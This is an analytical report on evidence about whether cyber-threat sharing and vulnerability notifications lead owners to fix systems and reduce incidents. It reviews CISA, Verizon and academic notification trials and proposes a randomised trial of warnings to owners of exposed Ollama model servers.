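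Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Software flaws were the starting point in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, and stolen or weak credentials in 13%, down from 22%. Part of the drop in credentials comes from a new category for elaborate deception, often by phone. Without that category, the credentials figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use credentials after they get in, and the figure rises to 39% when every stage of an attack is counted.

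Misconfiguration doesn't appear in those figures, because Verizon leaves out breaches caused by mistakes when it ranks the ways attackers get in. It counts misconfiguration separately as an error, along with misdirected emails and lost devices. Errors caused 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, yet Verizon also writes that they caused breaches slightly more often than the year before. These can both be true if the number of errors rose while the total number of breaches rose faster. Verizon had started collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which would make the total rise faster.

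Verizon's definition of a breach also excludes much of what happens to open AI systems, because it requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. If a stranger used a company's model server to write spam, the company would lose money and computing power, but Verizon would not count a breach unless data had also been disclosed.

Google could test its claim more directly by comparing the incident rate per thousand organisations among customers who joined in January 2024, before its baseline took effect, with the rate among those who joined that June. Both groups face the same attackers at the same time, so this would largely remove the effects of new software flaws and changes in attack methods.

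## Whether threat sharing changes settings or reduces incidents

A safer default protects an owner who does nothing, but a warning helps only if the owner receives it and acts. For shared information to prevent harm at an open model server, four things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody shares the information.
2. It reaches a person who can change the setting.
3. That person changes it.
4. The change stops an attack that would have done damage.

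A low rate at any step limits how many attacks warnings prevent. Suppose half of all warnings reach the right person, a fifth of those people fix their servers, and a tenth of the fixed servers would otherwise have suffered a serious attack. Then 1,000 warnings prevent 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 serious attacks. These numbers are made up. Researchers have measured in controlled trials how often warnings reach the right person and how often people act on them, but there is much less evidence on how many attacks the fixes prevent.

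### What CISA's automated programme shares

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviews Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's system for exchanging signs of attacks, every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals for indicators and defensive measures:

| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
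| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The sharp drop in 2022 came mostly from one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items. The agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a security platform that joined in March and passes on its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

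The 2024 total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of that company's items twice. The company's share works out at about 4.41 million items in each collection, which would be very unlikely if the items were different. Without the company, the total would be about 1.5 million. Sharing by everyone else grew by roughly 40% in 2024, while the reported total grew almost tenfold.

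The programme costs about $1 million a month, or around $114,000 a year for each participant. The cost per organisation reached is lower, because some participants are information-sharing centres that pass what they receive on to their members.

The number of threat items shared is a poor measure of their value. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information it shared. CISA officials later told the auditors that participants had more trouble picking out what mattered to their sector than handling the volume. CISA now attaches a score to each item to help them filter.

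The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those the auditors interviewed found the programme useful. Satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. CISA ended its separate exchange of classified indicators after concluding that the cost exceeded what "any assumed successes warranted".

### How little threat feeds overlap

Many companies also buy indicators from commercial vendors, which deliver them in a continuous stream called a feed. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap between them, or with four large open feeds. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the overlap was at most 4%, according to Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*. When an indicator did appear in both feeds,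 it reached the second about a month after the first, on average, while an attacker can change addresses in minutes.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much each vendor misses. If the two had searched independently, the share of one vendor's indicators that the other also found would estimate the other's coverage. By this estimate, each vendor found only about 4% of the indicators. The true coverage could be higher, because vendors with customers in different countries or industries will find different indicators.

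Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, likewise concluded that existing threat data has significant limitations for its intended uses. Gaps in the data don't affect an operator who closes a model server's port, because that blocks all outsiders, whether or not the data lists them.

### Getting a warning to the owner

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, distinguish between disclosure, which means telling a maker about a new weakness, and notification, which means telling owners that their systems have a known one. Their review includes ten notification campaigns published between 2014 and 2024. In the least successful, researchers notified the operators of 15,046 misconfigured servers that support internet-connected devices, and only 2.25% of the servers were fixed.

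High repair rates can mislead too, because some owners would have acted without a warning. Durumeric and colleagues notified operators about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in encryption software, and 57% of the notified machines were repaired. But the notice went out three weeks after the flaw became international news, and they had already excluded more than half of the vulnerable machines because their administrators probably couldn't fix them. They initially withheld the notice from some operators for comparison, and patching was nearly 50% higher among those who received it. About two-thirds of the repairs in the notified group would therefore have happened anyway.

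*You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), another campaign in the review, tested who should deliver the warning. Its targets included industrial equipment that was open to the internet and often had no login, much like an open model server. The researchers randomly assigned the operators of the affected networks to groups. They emailed some operators directly, sent other cases to national response teams, and asked US-CERT, the US government's team, to distribute others. A control group received no warning.

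After two days, 6.8% of the operators contacted directly had repaired at least one device, compared with 1.7% of those whose cases went to national teams and 1.0% of those whose cases went to US-CERT. After two weeks, detailed direct emails had produced three times the control group's repair rate, while going through US-CERT had made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had never passed the information on. This was one test of one team a decade ago, so it is weak evidence about CISA today, but it shows how an intermediary can fail to pass on a warning without the sender noticing.

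In this trial, at most 18% of operators acted on even the best version of the direct email, and repeating it did not help. Notices had no significant effect on owners of machines that criminals were using to flood websites with traffic. Many of those owners had probably ignored earlier warnings.

Vulnerability reports often fail to reach website owners. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign that sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, of which only 2,064 (5.8%) reached the owners. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives repairs at about 2.3% of the sites. Yet 25.5% of the sites were no longer exploitable after a month, so most of the improvement was unrelated to the reports. Comparison with a control group confirmed that the campaign had a real but marginal effect.

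Researchers usually look for owners' email addresses in public registration records, which are often missing or out of date, or guess at standard ones such as "info@". In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues instead used software to search the owners' websites for addresses. Mail servers accepted 87.8% of the messages sent to these addresses, but only 33.8% of those sent to standard ones. An open model server may have no website to search, which leaves the sender with only its network address.

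### What makes an owner act

The most encouraging results come from a trial with German websites whose Google Analytics settings did not shorten visitors' network addresses, which is a privacy problem. The researchers took contact details from each site's legal notice and randomly varied the medium, sender and message (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2020). They assigned 2,738 sites to receive a letter, 1,403 to receive an email and 606 to a control group (Maass, 2021, *Effective Notification Campaigns*).

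Utz and colleagues ran a much larger trial by email that included about 42,000 domains with an exposed Git repository (a store of program code that may contain passwords). The table compares the two trials. The figures for exposed code come from the researchers' statistical model, which covers domains where at least one message was delivered.

| Warning | Measured after | Repaired with a warning | Repaired without one |
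|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about the analytics setting | About a month | 44% | 7% |
| Email about the analytics setting | About a month | 34% | 7% |
| Email about exposed code | About a month | 13% | 10% |

The message made a large difference in the German trial. When it described only the harm to visitors' privacy, 30% of owners fixed the setting. Adding that the setting broke EU data protection law raised this to 43%, and mentioning the possible fine raised it to 50%. The most effective combination was a letter from a university law group that mentioned fines, after which about 61% of owners fixed the setting, compared with 18% after an email from computer scientists that mentioned only privacy.

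Utz and colleagues found no such benefit from warning about fines. They emailed sites in many countries, and recipients may take a fine more seriously when a law faculty warns of it in a printed letter. Warning the operator of an open model server about fines would be honest only in some cases. The furniture firm could break data protection law by exposing its customers' delivery records, but a hobbyist whose server holds no personal data probably wouldn't.

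The German researchers also provided a web page where owners could test their sites, and nearly half of the notified owners used it. After the first message, 65% of owners who had fixed the problem had run a test, compared with 12.5% of those who had not fixed it. Owners who already meant to act were more likely to use the page, so the page doesn't account for the whole difference. The median time from an owner's first test to the repair was 2.2 hours, which suggests that the work was quick once the owner started.

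An internet provider can also restrict a customer's connection until the problem is fixed. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this kind of quarantine among customers with vulnerable devices. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 86.6% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 75.1% of those who received only an email.

Email may account for little even of the second figure. Another trial covered 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, a program that takes over household equipment. Quarantine cleaned up 92% of the infections within 14 days. Email did no better than sending no warning, because 58% to 74% of infections disappeared without one. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so some owners probably removed it without knowing.

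A cloud provider could use a milder version on an open model server. It knows which customer rents the machine, and could block outside access to port 11434 while leaving the customer's website running. That would overcome both the missing address and the owner's inaction. It would also break the service of any customer who had opened the port on purpose, so the provider would need a quick way to reverse the block.

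### CISA's warnings and the KEV catalog

CISA also warns organisations directly. In 2023 its ransomware warning pilot sent 1,754 notices to operators of internet-accessible devices with weaknesses that ransomware gangs use. Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt report in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* that after 852 of the notices (49%), the device was patched, protected in another way or taken offline. The pilot had no control group, and some of this would have happened without the notices.

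Comparing the pilot with ordinary repair rates doesn't solve this. In the Verizon data, organisations fixed 65% of known exploited flaws within 28 days, mostly without a personal warning from the government. The pilot's 49% is lower, but it may have found the neglected devices that remained after more careful owners had patched theirs, in which case 49% would be impressive. CISA could measure the effect of its notices by delaying a randomly chosen half of a batch by two weeks and comparing repairs in the two groups before the delayed notices go out.

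Growth in enrolment could explain the improvement in the agency's figures for its free scanning service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* reports that the average number of exploitable services fell from 12 per enrolled organisation in August 2022 to about eight in August 2024. Enrolment grew by 201%, so about two-thirds of the organisations in the later average were new. If the original members still had 12 services each and the newcomers had six, the average would be (12 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 8, even if no organisation had closed any. Tracking the same organisations over time would rule this out.

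CISA also states that organisations fix weaknesses listed in its KEV catalog 3.5 times faster than other weaknesses. This comparison overstates the effect of listing, because owners would quickly fix many weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting even without the catalog. For federal agencies, the difference also reflects the deadlines they have to meet.

Repair has recently become slower. Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), which analyses the data the company supplied to Verizon, reports that 35% of vulnerability instances were still open after 28 days in the 2026 edition, up from 27% in the 2025 edition, which it describes as the best year on record. *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the yearly number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The median time from detection to closure stayed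 at nine days. This steady median is compatible with slower repair if it covers only closed instances, because it would then exclude the backlog.

These organisations already knew about their weaknesses but lacked the time to install patches, so more information would not have solved their problem. By contrast, a small firm with an open model server could easily fix it, but nobody has told the firm that it needs to.

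### From repairs to fewer incidents

According to CISA's *Information Sharing*, "the scope and magnitude of cyber events can be greatly decreased" by sharing information rapidly. CISA gives no figures for this, and neither do the trials described above, which counted repairs rather than incidents.

A repair doesn't always prevent an incident, because the system might never have been attacked without it, or an intruder might already have been inside. In Google's records of hijacked websites from 2014 and 2015, more than 12% of the cleaned sites were hijacked again within 30 days. Some owners had removed the visible damage but left the weakness that let the attacker in.

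Comparing members of a sharing body with other organisations would not show whether joining reduces incidents, because the two groups differ before anyone joins. A bank with a full-time security team is more likely to join than a furniture shop. The team would prevent some incidents even without membership, which would make membership look more useful than it is. But criminals have more reason to attack a bank, which would make membership look less useful. Some organisations may also join because they have just been attacked.

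Recorded incidents can also rise when security improves. Suppose 100 organisations outside a sharing body suffer 100 intrusions in a year and notice 30 of them, while 100 similar members suffer 80 but notice 48 with the help of shared indicators. The members would record 60% more incidents despite suffering 20% fewer. The average cost per recorded incident can mislead too, because members may record small intrusions that others never notice.

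A fairer test would measure harm that is hard to miss, such as days when a service was down or money paid to restore it. If a sharing body had more applicants than places, it could admit them in random order and compare the early members with those still waiting. A sender could randomly delay some warnings about exposed systems, as the Heartbleed researchers did, and follow both groups of recipients for longer.

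The lapses in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act offer a cruder test, and only of the first link. Monthly counts of shared indicators could show whether volume fell during the six-week lapse in 2025 by close to the 80 to 90% that one congressional staffer had guessed. A small fall would be inconclusive, because companies that expected a quick renewal might have kept sharing. CISA would also have to count its largest contributor separately, because that contributor alone could shift the total.

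### The free-riding argument

Economists have a general reason to expect companies to share too little. Suppose a company spends $2,000 preparing a report on an attack, and the report saves each of 99 other members $100. The other members gain $9,900 in total, but the company that wrote the report loses $2,000. Every member would rather read reports than write them, and if they all act on that, no reports get written. Members might also spend less on detecting attacks themselves because they expect others to report them.

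CISA's programme fits this prediction in part. A single participant supplied most of the items in 2024, and some federal agencies told CISA they were reluctant to spend resources preparing their information for outsiders. Others had less selfish reasons for not sharing more, such as thinking they had nothing unique to offer or having policies that limited sharing to their own sector.

But reading shared information doesn't use it up. A member that uses it to block an attack gains even if it contributes nothing, and the contributor loses nothing further. Contributors can benefit too, such as when a warning protects a supplier they depend on or a security company's reports attract customers. A sharing body can also require members to contribute in return for access, although a strict rule would shut out small organisations, which have the least to contribute and often need the most help. Automation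 also reduces the work of contributing. The platform that joined CISA's programme in 2024 shares indicators as its customers supply data, so each item presumably takes little extra work.

The argument applies much less to warnings about open systems. A network's owner can receive the Shadowserver Foundation's warnings about open databases without giving anything in return, and the warnings would work just as well if every recipient were a free rider. The scanning still needs funding, but a few governments or companies can provide that.

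### Testing warnings on open model servers

None of the trials above involved model servers, and public counts of open Ollama servers can't show whether warnings work. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter post, repeated Cisco's 2025 search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000 servers, up from 1,139. More people had installed Ollama by then, and the search engine had become better at recognising it, so the rise can't be attributed to Cisco's publicity. A fall wouldn't prove that a warning had worked either, because the same factors would affect it.

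Tracking particular servers is better, but a study also needs a control group whose owners aren't emailed. Many Ollama servers are online only briefly. If a researcher emailed the owners and scanned again a month later, some servers would have disappeared because their addresses had changed or somebody had switched them off, and the researcher would wrongly count them as repaired. The control group would lose servers in the same way, so the difference between the groups would show the effect of the warning.

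Such a trial is feasible. The number of servers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the repair rates without and with a warning. In the trial with exposed code, these were about 7.2% and 8.9% after one week, counting all domains whether or not the email arrived. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,000 servers per group. The estimates from Hou and colleagues imply that well over 100,000 Ollama servers were open in 2025, which is enough for such a trial. Comparing quarantine with email would take only about 180 servers per group if the repair rates matched those of the internet provider's customers.

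Researchers would have to assign all of one owner's servers to the same group, since a person warned about one machine may fix the others. This reduces the independent evidence, so the trial would need more servers than the formula gives. Researchers would also have to check whether a server had closed or just moved, and warn the control group at the end.

Cloud companies are best placed to run the trial because they can contact customers and see whether a machine has been switched off or has only changed its address. The newsletter post found about 7,600 exposed Ollama servers in the European Union and argued that hosting companies there promote machines for running models without explaining the risks well enough. A willing company could warn half of the affected customers through their accounts and block the port for the other half.

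Some owners may be glad to shut down their servers. In the German website trial, some owners responded to the warning by taking down sites they no longer needed. Of the 254 EU servers the author sampled, only 8 to 12% had a model loaded at any one time, though the others may still have been in use, since Ollama by default unloads a model after five idle minutes.
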